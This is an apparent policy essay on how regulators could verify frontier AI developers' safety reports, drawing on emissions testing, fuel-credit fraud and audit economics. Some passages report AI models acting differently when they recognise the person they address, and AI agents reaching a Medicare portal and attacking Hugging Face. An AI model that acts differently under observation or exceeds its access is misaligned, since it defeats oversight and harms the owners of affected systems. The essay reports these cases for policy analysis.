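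*From Laboratory to Road*, a study by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found the same trend in combined data from several countries. In 2001, new cars emitted on average about 9 percent more carbon dioxide on the road than in the official test. By 2015, they emitted about 42 percent more. Fuel use rises in proportion, so a new car rated at 5 litres per 100 kilometres would have used about 5.5 litres on the road in 2001 and about 7.1 litres in 2015.

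Each new type of car had its own approval, and the gap was there on the day the car left the showroom, so it wasn't mainly due to certificates getting old. Manufacturers had become better at passing a test whose details they knew. If Larkfield's verifier runs the same predictable test on every new model, even a fresh certificate for each one could have the same problem.

Reynaert and Sallee also found that buyers probably gained on balance, because gaming the test was cheaper than improving the car and carmakers passed on some of the savings in lower prices. A similar gain for customers would offer little reassurance with frontier AI, because many of the people at risk are not customers.

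The EU later changed both the test and the checks that follow it. A more realistic laboratory test began to replace the old one in 2017, and regulators added road tests for some pollutants. Since September 2020, national authorities have had to test a minimum number of cars already on the market, and the European Commission can run its own tests and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car. New cars also now carry a device that records their actual fuel use. In 2024, the Commission reported that petrol and diesel cars from 2021 used around 20 percent more fuel on the road than in the new test. That is an improvement, though probably due in large part to the better laboratory test.

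Volkswagen's software detected when some diesel cars were in a laboratory and reduced their nitrogen oxide emissions only then. AI verifiers may face a milder version of this problem. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the non-profit Transluce found frontier models behave differently depending on whom they think they are talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to be more cautious with employees of AI companies. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognized the person, but newer ones no longer do. A method that worked on one model might therefore mislead a verifier who uses it on a newer model months later.

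Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO applying for a licence would have to explain how it would keep its methods up to date, and the government would have to revoke the licence if technological change made those methods obsolete.

### Renewable fuel that did not exist

Fuel companies in the United States have to show that enough renewable fuel enters the national supply. They can do this by buying credits that renewable fuel producers create as they make fuel. Under rules from 2010, a producer needed an independent engineer to visit its plant and confirm that it could make the fuel it claimed before it could register with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The engineer repeated the review every three years. Producers also filed regular reports and had an accountant check their records every year.

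The engineering review could show that a plant could make biodiesel, but not that it would make any the following month. Between November 2011 and April 2012, the EPA accused three companies of creating about 140 million invalid credits. One of them, Clean Green Fuel in Maryland, had produced no biodiesel. Its owner went to prison, but fuel companies that had bought the credits in good faith still had to replace them.

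The EPA responded in 2014 with a voluntary quality assurance programme. A producer can hire an EPA-registered auditor to review its records every quarter and visit the plant, usually twice a year. The auditor compares the credits with the raw materials the producer bought and the fuel it made and sold. Buyers get some legal protection if a verified credit later turns out to be invalid, so they have a reason to prefer producers that join.

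The same distinction applies to AI reports. Larkfield's verifier can confirm in January that the company has the staff and equipment to run four cyberattack tests each quarter, but someone still has to check the logs to find out whether it ran them.

But repeated audits did not eliminate fraud. In 2017, the EPA moved to bar one auditor, Genscape, from verifying credits after it had approved tens of millions of credits that the agency considered fraudulent. The programme is good evidence that a registration review is not enough, and regular visits may not be enough either.

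### Could a certificate lapse when something changes?

Supporters of initial certification can reasonably reply that the law could list the changes that matter and make a certificate lapse when one occurs, rather than after a fixed time. A developer that changed nothing important would then avoid pointless checks. The EU's certificates for high-risk systems partly work this way.

The difficulty is defining an important change. The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act tries to do this with two definitions. A "material modification" is a significant change to a developer's framework, including to how it assesses or reduces catastrophic risk. A "substantial modification" is a significant change in how a model is deployed that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The Act's examples are adding a feature, letting customers fine-tune the model and releasing its weights.

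The table applies these definitions to changes at Larkfield.

| Change | Does it fit a definition? |
|---|---|
| Larkfield raises its danger threshold for cyberattacks | Yes, it is a material modification |
| It gives a public model a new tool that could make cyberattacks easier | Yes, if the tool makes a new risk assessment necessary |
| It lets an unreleased model run unsupervised inside the company | Probably not, because "deploy" means making a model available to others |
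| Outsiders discover a way around the safety filters | No, because Larkfield has changed nothing |

The third row is the most worrying. The attack on Hugging Face came from agents in a company's own test, so a rule about how developers deploy models to others might not have covered it. The definition of a substantial modification is somewhat circular, because a change counts only if it makes a risk assessment necessary, but Larkfield may not know whether one is necessary until it has looked at the risk.

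A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to set criteria for both kinds of modification within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Larkfield would then usually make the first decision about whether a change qualifies, as it does under the state laws. Outsiders might never learn about a change that Larkfield considered minor.

Anthropic described the changes in its April revision as mostly clarifications and did not consider them significant, but acknowledged that the new definition of the threshold for automated research involved "some substantive changes". A verifier might reasonably consider such a revision material even if the company honestly did not.

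Under the FRONTIER Act, even a change that clearly qualified would not automatically bring in a verifier. Larkfield would only have to publish a new transparency report or a justification. If Larkfield were large enough to need an IVO, the IVO would have to report when an earlier favorable finding no longer holds. That duty could cover all four rows in the table, but only if the IVO noticed the problem. For other large developers, the next check would be the annual compliance audit.

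A stricter law could make every qualifying change end the certificate. Suppose such a law had applied to Anthropic in 2026, with the Responsible Scaling Policy as the certified framework. If the policy's rewrite, each revision of a danger threshold and each of the four launches from June to September had counted, a certificate issued in January would have needed eight renewals by September 22. Verifying every framework revision, every transparency report for those launches and the two quarterly summaries due in the same period would have taken eleven checks, so the saving from certification would have been fairly small. If Anthropic had decided which changes counted, there might have been only two or three renewals, but the public would have had to trust its judgement about the changes in dispute.

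A better rule would certify different things for different periods. A certificate for Larkfield's procedures for keeping logs and approving releases could last a year, unless the company changed them or had a serious incident. Certification of its claims about a model's capabilities, and about whether its safeguards can contain that model, should lapse when a more capable model comes into use, including inside the company. According to Mathur, Amodei has proposed mandatory risk assessments before a developer trains a new frontier model or uses it internally. Doing a new check then would be better than waiting until the day of public release.

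Larkfield should also have to send the verifier a list of all changes to its models, safeguards and framework, so that the verifier can decide which ones matter. This would prevent Larkfield from keeping its certificate valid simply by calling a change minor. The verifier would therefore remain involved after the initial certification.

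## Whether developers would report accurately without a check

Larkfield itself would write the list of changes for its verifier, so it could leave something off that list just as it left the fifth test out of its quarterly summary. How much checking a law needs depends partly on how often developers have a reason to leave things out and on what already discourages them from doing so.

### Where a developer's interests meet the public's

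A developer and its regulator want many of the same things. Neither wants a model to help someone build a weapon. After a disaster, Larkfield would lose customers and face lawsuits, and much stricter laws would probably follow. Its managers also need accurate test results themselves, because they can't fix a danger they don't know about.

Customers can reward openness too. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose, and the top three all sell mainly to other businesses. Business customers, such as banks, may well ask harder questions about a model than individual users do.

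But Larkfield would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe, because a company can lose no more than it owns. The public would bear the rest, so even a well-run developer may accept more risk than the public would. Larkfield would also gain the most from moving fast. If Larkfield reports the fifth test, it may have to spend weeks adding safeguards while a rival releases a similar model.

Secrecy and liability also discourage full reports. A detailed account of a test can show competitors what a company is building and attackers where it is weak. A written record that managers knew about a dangerous result is useful to anyone who later sues.

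The last conflict arises when a company reports whether its computing power exceeds the legal threshold. The Illinois act counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run. Suppose a company used 9 × 10^25 operations in the original run and 2 × 10^25 afterwards. Its total of 1.1 × 10^26 is above the threshold, but it could report a figure below the threshold by leaving out the later operations. Large developers in Illinois must also pay a share of what the state spends on administering the act, which gives companies a small additional incentive to avoid that classification.

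These pressures probably produce few outright lies and are more likely to affect which tests a company runs, whether it calls a change "substantial" and how much detail it puts in a summary. The report can mislead even if each of these choices is defensible.

### What regulators want

Regulators have their own interests, including avoiding blame. If a state official reads Larkfield's summary, asks for the logs and overlooks a problem, the public may blame the official for a later accident. An official who never asked for the logs can say that the company concealed the problem. Fear of blame can also lead regulators to demand far more paperwork than anyone will read, since they don't lose sales when a release is late.

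Regulators may also favor what they can easily count. It is much easier for an office to report that every developer filed on time than to report whether the filings were true. Larkfield's incomplete summary would count as a success because it was filed on time, on July 30. Incident totals have the same problem, because a year with few reported incidents may have been safe, or companies may have kept quiet. An office that wants its law to look effective has a reason to assume the year was safe.

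### When accuracy pays

Let g be what a developer gains from a misstatement, p the probability that someone catches it, and F the penalty. The developer expects to lose p × F on average, so accuracy pays when:

pF ≥ g

Dividing by F gives the lowest probability of detection that makes lying unprofitable, which is g/F.

Suppose Larkfield has revenue of $600 million a year, and its next model will bring in a fifth of that, or $10 million a month. Hiding a failed test lets Larkfield release the model a month earlier and make an extra $10 million in sales. For simplicity, g is also $10 million, although the profit would be smaller.

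Illinois caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. At the FRONTIER Act's $1 million a day, a violation that lasted 180 days, for example, could cost $180 million.

The table shows how likely detection must be before accuracy pays, assuming that the court imposes the maximum penalty.

| Gain from the misstatement | Illinois, first violation | Illinois, later violation | FRONTIER Act, 180 days |
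|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10% | 3.3% | 0.06% |
| $1 million | 100% | 33% | 0.6% |
| $10 million | No probability is high enough | No probability is high enough | 5.6% |
| $100 million | No probability is high enough | No probability is high enough | 56% |

The Illinois penalty would not deter Larkfield even if Larkfield were certain to be caught, because it would pay $1 million and keep $9 million. The Attorney General might treat the false statement and a breach of the framework as two violations, but the resulting $4 million penalty would still be too small to deter Larkfield.

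Audits deter misreporting much more when the penalties are large. If an audit raises the chance of detection from 2 percent to 30 percent, the expected Illinois fine rises from $20,000 to $300,000, which is still small compared with $10 million. The expected federal penalty rises from $3.6 million to $54 million. When penalties are small, audits can still find errors, but a company that cares only about the fine has little reason to avoid making them.

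The federal figures are based on assumptions that favor the bill. They apply only if Larkfield knowingly hides the test in a transparency report, because the bill has no equivalent penalty for a false quarterly summary. They are also maximums, and a court could impose much less.

The chance of detection depends partly on who can enforce the law. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that only the Attorney General can sue for the Illinois penalties and that private parties have no right to sue. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive reports and enforce its penalties, according to Rep. Trahan's office. Additional enforcers might notice more inaccuracies, though they would mostly be reading the same reports.

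### Reputation and honest mistakes

For a large company, the fine may be smaller than the other losses from getting caught. Suppose exposure would also cost Larkfield $50 million in cancelled contracts. Its total loss in Illinois would be $51 million, and a 20 percent chance of detection would make the expected loss greater than the $10 million gain. Publishing audit findings could therefore deter more than the fine does.

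Reputation can also encourage concealment, because customers may leave when they read that a model crossed a danger threshold. If an honest report would cost Larkfield $20 million in sales, it gains $30 million rather than $10 million by hiding the result, and the chance of detection needed to deter this rises to about 59 percent. Confidentiality weakens both effects, because customers who never see a quarterly summary won't leave over an honest one and may not learn of a false one.

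The formula also assumes that a developer knows its statement is wrong. If Larkfield makes an honest mistake, it does not weigh g against pF, although the prospect of a penalty may make it check its work more carefully.

Verifiers make mistakes as well. If they wrongly fault an accurate report with probability q, Larkfield risks a penalty even when it is honest, and the condition becomes:

(p − q)F ≥ g

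If a false report has a 30 percent chance of being caught, a true one has a 10 percent chance of being wrongly judged false, and the penalty is $180 million, honesty saves Larkfield $36 million on average. It would save $54 million if true reports were never penalized. The good-faith exceptions in the state laws reduce the risk of penalizing honest companies, but they also make it harder to punish a company that can plausibly claim to have been mistaken.

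### Lower penalties for owning up

A regulator can spend less on checking if developers report their own violations. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to the standard model of law enforcement, in which the authorities catch only some offenders. They found two advantages. The authorities need not spend money finding people who come forward, and those people face a certain penalty instead of risking a larger one.

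If Larkfield has a 10 percent chance of paying $180 million, its expected penalty is $18 million. The regulator can offer to charge slightly less than that if Larkfield confesses. This gives Larkfield a reason to confess while making it hardly any cheaper to break the law.

A daily penalty can instead discourage developers from confessing. Suppose Larkfield has hidden a result for 30 days and would owe $30 million if it confessed now. If it stays silent, it has a 10 percent chance of paying $180 million, an average cost of $18 million. Confessing would have cost less than silence during the first 17 days, but it becomes more expensive with each day of delay. Capping penalties for developers that confess would fix this. The Illinois penalty depends on the severity of the violation, but the penalty clause includes no discount for self-reporting.

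Self-reporting works only if someone might otherwise discover the violation. With no chance of detection, a company does better by staying silent than by paying even a small fine. Lower penalties for self-reported violations can therefore reduce the number of checks a regulator needs, but not to zero. They also do not help with mistakes that the developer has not found.

*Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) models a regulator that wants a company both to comply and to admit when it doesn't. The best arrangement in the model is to inspect at regular intervals but suspend inspections while the company reports that it is out of compliance. Suspending them makes sense when the only question is whether the company complies, because an inspector would learn nothing by confirming the company's admission. If a developer reported that an AI model was dangerous, the regulator would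 still need to know how bad the problem was.

### Fixed dates or surprise visits

The simplest inspection game shows why regulators should commit in advance to checking reports. A regulator chooses whether to check a report, and a company chooses whether to falsify it, without either knowing the other's choice. If the company were always honest, the regulator would save money by never checking, but then the company would falsify its reports.

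In equilibrium, the regulator and the company therefore both act unpredictably. The regulator checks with probability g/F, just often enough that cheating brings no profit on average. The company falsifies enough of its reports that the average benefit of a check equals its cost. If a check costs $200,000 and catching a false report is worth $2 million to the regulator, the company falsifies 10 percent of its reports.

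The fine doesn't appear in that second calculation, so raising it leaves the company cheating as much as before, while the regulator checks less often. A law that fixes the rate of checks in advance avoids this, because the regulator can't cut back on checks when companies seem honest. This is another reason not to leave every check to an office's discretion, as the good-cause rule in antidumping law largely does.

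The regulator must also decide when to check. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a company whose quality is either high or low and changes unpredictably over time. Effort, which outsiders cannot see, costs the company money but makes high quality more likely. Each inspection also costs money, and it publicly reveals the company's quality without error. The company faces no fines, but it earns more when its reputation is better. The regulator wants the company to make full effort throughout and commits to an inspection policy at the start.

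The best timing depends on why the regulator is inspecting:

- If it mainly wants to motivate the company, inspections should be random, with the same chance of a visit at every moment. With fixed dates, the company could work hard just before each visit and relax afterwards, which economists call window dressing.
- If it mainly wants information, inspections should come at fixed intervals. A random visit might come soon after the last one, when there is little new to learn.
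- If it wants both, each company should get a period without inspections after a visit. When that period ends, the regulator inspects some companies at once and puts the others in a pool for random inspection.

Under the mixed policy, Larkfield might have no visits for six months after its January examination. It might then have a visit in July, or else face the same chance of a visit each month until one took place.

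The mixed policy seems closest to what AI regulators need, since they want both to discourage careless work and to learn how dangerous the models are. But the theory assumes that a company's quality is equally likely to change in any week, and Larkfield might release a much more capable model in March. A new model or a serious incident should end the inspection-free period. Verifiers also can't determine a model's safety perfectly, so passing one inspection would justify less confidence than it does in the theory.

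Varas and colleagues expect the case for fixed inspection dates to be stronger when a company already has other reasons to behave well, such as fines or its own concern for quality. Large federal penalties might therefore reduce the need for surprise visits. The best schedule also depends on the company's main job. Random inspections can work better when that job is to prevent breakdowns, because a careless company may expect an accident before a distant scheduled visit and so pay little attention to the visit, while scheduled inspections can work better when the job is to achieve a breakthrough. Frontier developers do both, so theory alone can't settle which kind of inspection to use.

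*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reaches a similar mixture with a less mathematical argument. It compares ad hoc, periodic, event-triggered and unannounced reviews, and suggests that periodic reviews could provide a baseline while event-triggered ones respond to material changes in risk. It also points out that unannounced inspections are standard in nuclear safeguards, drug manufacturing and food hygiene.

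Letting the developer pick the date of a review is probably the worst choice. Homewood and colleagues warn that companies that commission reviews without a fixed schedule might commission them only when their compliance looks good. Larkfield would have some freedom to do this in Illinois, where the act does not set the timing of the annual audit.

### Cleaner air on the days that counted

American air pollution rules are an unusually good test of what happens when people know the date of a check. The Environmental Protection Agency requires counties to keep fine particles in the air below set limits. To save money, many monitoring sites measure particles only one day in six, and the agency publishes the calendar a year ahead.

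Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used daily satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to compare pollution on the one day in six when ground monitors ran with pollution on the other five. The comparison covered the areas around 1,193 sites in 563 counties. Weather and traffic should not follow a six-day cycle, so a repeated dip in pollution on monitored days would suggest that someone was responding to the monitoring schedule.

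Particle pollution was on average 1.6 percent lower on monitored days, a small difference, similar to that between weekdays and weekends. But the gap exceeded 7 percent when a county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual standard, which is when a bad reading could do the county the most harm. The gap disappeared when pollution was far below the standard.

Several comparisons make the result more convincing. Zou found no gap around monitors that ran every day. Where a monitor that ran every sixth day was shut down, the gap disappeared because pollution rose on the days it would have run and changed little on the others. The monitor had apparently been recording unusually clean days. At sites that measured every third day, the gap was below 0.3 percent and not statistically significant, which suggests that more frequent checks may help even if they are predictable.

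Local governments may have played a part. When they expect bad air, they issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy, and they were about 10 percent more likely to do this on monitored days. The officials were supposed to protect people every day, but their counties faced penalties only for pollution that the monitors recorded.

Some may also have avoided taking measurements at all. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested whether monitors tended to shut down on days when local governments had forecast bad air. They examined more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters that showed this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. The missing readings were therefore not random, and an auditor who checked only the recorded numbers could have found them all correct.

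The comparison with AI is limited because Larkfield's test logs remain, while polluted air blows away. A verifier who arrives every January can examine logs from the whole year, so a predictable date matters less for an audit of records. Unannounced checks are worth making for anything the verifier has to observe directly, such as whether staff keep the safety filters off during a test or how closely they watch an agent. They are also worth making because Larkfield could decide not to run a test, or not to keep its log, in the months before a scheduled visit.

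### What the record of AI developers shows

A developer's report can be false, or it can be accurate but arrive after people needed it. A developer can also omit a fact or publish no report at all, which leaves outsiders with nothing to check. The public evidence about AI developers is strongest on missing information, which is also the easiest of these failures for outsiders to see.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index asks companies about 100 items, from training data to the effects of their products. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The 2025 index (Wan et al.) found that training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests used to judge its model, and a good test score means much less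 if the model has already seen the questions.

The fall from 58 to 41 exaggerates the change in companies' behavior, because the researchers revised the questions and scored a different group of companies. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it remained one of the most open companies overall.

The results also suggest that concern for reputation motivates disclosure only up to a point. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but see little to gain from a high one. The index measures whether companies disclose information without checking that it is true, so it provides little evidence about lying.

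AI companies have an uneven record on voluntary promises. In 2023, leading companies made safety and security commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored them on how well their public conduct matched those commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored at least 60 percent, even without any enforcement.

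A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promises, because the study relied on public information, the promises were often vague, and nobody had set up a way to monitor compliance. Apple, for instance, might have done more than it disclosed. This uncertainty remained two years after the promises, which is a good reason to require evidence along with a commitment.

SB 53 made some of these promises enforceable. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with High cybersecurity risk. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, which it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex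 could do.

This was a dispute about compliance, not clear evidence of a false report. OpenAI had said publicly that it was treating the model as High risk, which is how outsiders knew to ask about the safeguards. But the company had written the rule, interpreted it and judged whether it applied to the model. A compliance auditor could have examined how OpenAI's staff understood the rule before the release. New York's proposed amendment would also require a verifier to report where a framework was too vague to assess.

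The clearest example of late reporting is OpenAI's delay in telling Australia that one of the company's agents had gained access to a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Delay alone doesn't show an intention to hide something, since a company may need time to work out what its agent did. In the Hugging Face attack, for instance, the victim disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely cause. But even if the eventual report is accurate, an agency can't protect its systems or warn patients until it hears about the intrusion.

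American state laws might not have required a report if the same thing had happened there, because they count loss of control as a critical safety incident only when someone is hurt or killed. A verifier can't fix a legal definition that excludes such incidents. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others concludes that California needs to ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents. The federal FRONTIER Act may cover more of these cases, since Rep. Trahan's office lists loss of control in the bill's definition without mentioning injury.

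There is also evidence of candor. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical," and Anthropic admitted that its threshold for automated AI research was getting harder to rule out, though neither disclosure made the model easier to sell. Wan and colleagues note that several companies have acknowledged needing safeguards to bring biological risks to an acceptable level before release. Developers also sometimes disclose more simply because someone asks. In 2024, when the index's researchers asked companies to submit reports, the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 items.

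None of these cases establishes that a developer knowingly filed a false safety report. They can't establish that false reports are rare either, because outsiders mostly learn about the problems that companies disclose or fail to contain. A regulator could estimate how often reports are wrong by having verifiers check a random sample. If they checked 20 reports and found no errors, the regulator could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 14 percent of all reports contained errors the verifiers could detect. Checking only the reports that incidents or complaints call into question would not produce such an estimate, because those reports are the most likely to be wrong.

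## Whether a verifier paid by the developer can be independent

Checking a random sample of reports shows how often they are wrong only if the verifiers report what they find. Suppose Larkfield hires a verifier every year, as Illinois will require, and the verifier earns $400,000 a year in profit from the work. In the first year, the verifier discovers that Larkfield left the fifth test out of a quarterly summary. If it hopes to keep Larkfield as a client for another five years, reporting the omission plainly puts $2 million in profit at risk. Illinois forbids Larkfield to make the payment depend on the result, but Larkfield can pay the bill in full and hire a different verifier the next year.

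An initial certification creates less of this pressure because the verifier does not expect repeat work from the developer, although it may still want other developers to see it as friendly. Verifying every cycle therefore brings both more scrutiny and a conflict of interest.

### How a developer can influence a finding

A developer can influence an audit before anyone signs a contract. Larkfield could ask three verifiers how strictly they would read its framework and hire the least strict one. Even if all three were honest, Larkfield would still get a lenient audit.

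Payment and familiarity also seem to affect what auditors report. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in factories that supply large brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory itself paid for the audit, and when the individual auditor had been there before. This is what one would expect if auditors go easier on people who pay them or whom they know. But the study was observational, and a factory may have fewer violations on a second visit because it fixed some after the first.

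A developer also controls what a verifier sees. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. Larkfield could hand over every log and still prevent the verifier from talking to the engineer who ran the fifth test.

Finally, the developer may control what the verifier can publish. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and did not consider it an audit, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. Its access has improved considerably since. But for its 2026 report on risks from AI agents inside four companies, METR still gave each company a private report and let that company approve which non-public evidence could appear in the public report, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

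METR took no money from those companies and still had the last two problems, so refusing payment does not solve them. A non-profit that depends on a developer's goodwill for access also risks losing that access.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on whether paying auditors differently changes what they report comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there with a high potential to pollute must hire an outside auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. The regulator certified the auditors, but each factory chose and paid its own.

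Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. The 240 factories in the control group kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers made several changes at once:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
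- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a fixed rate high enough to cover the cost of taking real measurements.
- They sent independent technical staff to repeat a random sample of the auditors' readings, a procedure known as back-checking.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles from chimneys, while back-checks at the same kind of factory found that 59 percent did. Across all the pollutants compared, about 29 percent of control-group readings falsely showed compliance. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, which would leave roughly 6 percent.

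The factories' pollution also fell by a modest average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so those factories had the most to lose. The more honest audits might have achieved much less if nobody had acted on them.

The experiment can't show that central payment alone caused the effect, because every factory in the reformed group also got randomly assigned auditors, the new fee and the threat of back-checks. The bonus for accuracy also began for all of them at the same time. The researchers could rule out that the reform simply attracted better auditors, because some auditors worked in both groups and reported more truthfully under the new rules.

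This suggests that a legislature regulating AI should copy the whole package, not just the cheapest part. Back-checking would suit some of a verifier's work very well. A second team could reread Larkfield's logs, or rerun one of its cyberattack tests, and compare results. Back-checking would work less well for an adequacy assessment, because two honest teams may disagree.

### Facebook's privacy assessments

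Facebook's experience is closer to the proposed AI audits, because an outside professional examined a technology company's programme. In 2011, Facebook agreed to settle charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had deceived users about privacy. The settlement required an independent assessment of Facebook's privacy programme every two years for 20 years, and Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to carry out the assessments.

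PwC's assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information. In December 2015, the *Guardian* had reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was using data harvested from Facebook users without their knowledge. Facebook later estimated that the harvesting affected up to 87 million people.

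The payment may not have been the main problem. Megan Gray argued in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018) that such assessments often relied on assertions by the company's own managers. PwC could then find that Facebook had the controls it described without establishing whether those controls protected anyone. Similarly, an Illinois auditor could confirm that a developer complied with an undemanding framework without establishing whether the framework protected anyone.

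When the FTC settled with Facebook again in 2019, for $5 billion, it kept the assessments but changed the terms. The FTC must approve the assessor and can remove it. Facebook may not mislead the assessor, which must gather and test evidence independently instead of relying mainly on managers' statements. In 2023, the FTC said the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the company's programme. Meta (formerly Facebook) disputed the FTC's case against it. The company was still paying for the assessments, so this is some evidence that a paid assessor can report problems when the client does not have the final say over who does the assessment or how. But it is only one case, and the company knew the FTC was watching closely.

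### What inspectors find when they check financial auditors

Supporters of AI audits often point to accounting. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, argues in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that auditors stake their reputation on each opinion, and that one fraud can destroy an audit firm, as happened to Arthur Andersen after it approved Enron's accounts.

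After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects a selection of audits each year, so the United States does not rely on auditors' reputations alone. In its 2024 inspections, the board found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 39 percent of the audits it reviewed, down from 46 percent in 2023. The 2024 rate was 20 percent at the four largest firms.

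These figures overstate how often audits fail, because the board deliberately picks many risky ones to inspect. A deficient audit also doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. Still, these auditors have detailed standards, face lawsuits for careless work and know that inspectors may review their files. AI verifiers would probably not do better, since they have few agreed standards and Illinois has no body that must inspect their work.

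### Comparing the remedies

The table shows how far each arrangement takes the verifier out of the client's hands.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the verifier? | Who pays? | Who rechecks the verifier's work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Nobody has to |
| FRONTIER Act, section 5 | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Not specified, but IVOs must disclose their funding | Commerce can order another assessment |
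| Facebook after 2019 | Facebook, with FTC approval | Facebook | No routine recheck |
| Gujarat reform | Random assignment | Central pool | Independent staff, on a random sample |

Section 5 of the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act is much stricter than the Illinois act. To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, disclose its funding sources and audit its own staff and leaders for conflicts. Much depends on how the Commerce Department interprets independence. An IVO that earns all its revenue from three AI developers seems unlikely to qualify, so few IVOs could qualify if only AI developers pay them.

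The bill would also require an IVO to send its report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, and to describe any material limit on what it could see. If an official thought Larkfield had redacted too much from the public version, Commerce would have 30 days to review the redactions and could read the full text to do so.

Commerce would have to revoke an IVO's licence if the IVO lost its independence, departed seriously from its approved plan or failed to meet its duties under section 5. It would also have to do so if models the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to make the recommended fixes. This gives the IVO a strong reason to find problems, but it may also encourage the IVO to recommend every fix it can think of so that it can blame the developer later. If only two or three IVOs existed,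 Commerce might hesitate to revoke a licence that several developers depended on.

Other sanctions are weak. The bill forbids an IVO from knowingly misleading anyone in its reports, but the fines in section 5 apply only to developers. A licensed IVO would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless a victim proved wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This immunity may help to attract verifiers, who could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe, but a merely careless IVO would risk little beyond its licence.

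Fathom, which helped to draft the bill's language, argues that licensed verifiers should compete and that the threat of revocation would keep them accountable. Competition could improve their methods, but verifiers who compete for developers' business may also compete to be lenient. Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at private, state-licensed garages in New York. Garages with more local competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that in a market without government, verifiers who depended on AI companies for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff".

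### What the states have started

California took a first step in September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed two laws. SB 813 asks the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for IVOs, according to the Transparency Coalition, whose experts testified at hearings on the measures. AB 1405 creates a public registry and bars unregistered people or companies from offering or conducting AI audits.

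Standards would make it harder for Larkfield to find a verifier that would read its framework leniently, since every verifier would have to apply similar rules. The state would at least know from the registry who is doing the work. But the Gujarat auditors also had certificates, and they still falsified readings when factories chose and paid them. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the California bills. As the Coalition describes them, neither bill stops a developer from choosing its own verifier.

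Virginia has only commissioned a study. HB 797 directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to recommend legislation for licensing IVOs. The Coalition expects legislators to consider that legislation in early 2027. The commission could still propose that the state assign verifiers.

If the regulator assigned the verifier, Larkfield could not shop around for one, and most of the verifier's fear of losing a client would go away. The regulator would have to check for conflicts of interest and make sure the verifier could protect Larkfield's secrets. With so few verifiers, random assignment may be impossible, but the regulator could still choose among those with the right skills.

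Under **pooled fees**, each developer would pay into a fund, and the state would pay verifiers from it. Listed companies and brokers already finance the accounting oversight board through a levy, and large developers in Illinois must contribute to the cost of administering the act. The fund would work best if verifiers were also assigned, because if Larkfield could still pick its verifier, it would still decide which verifier the state paid.

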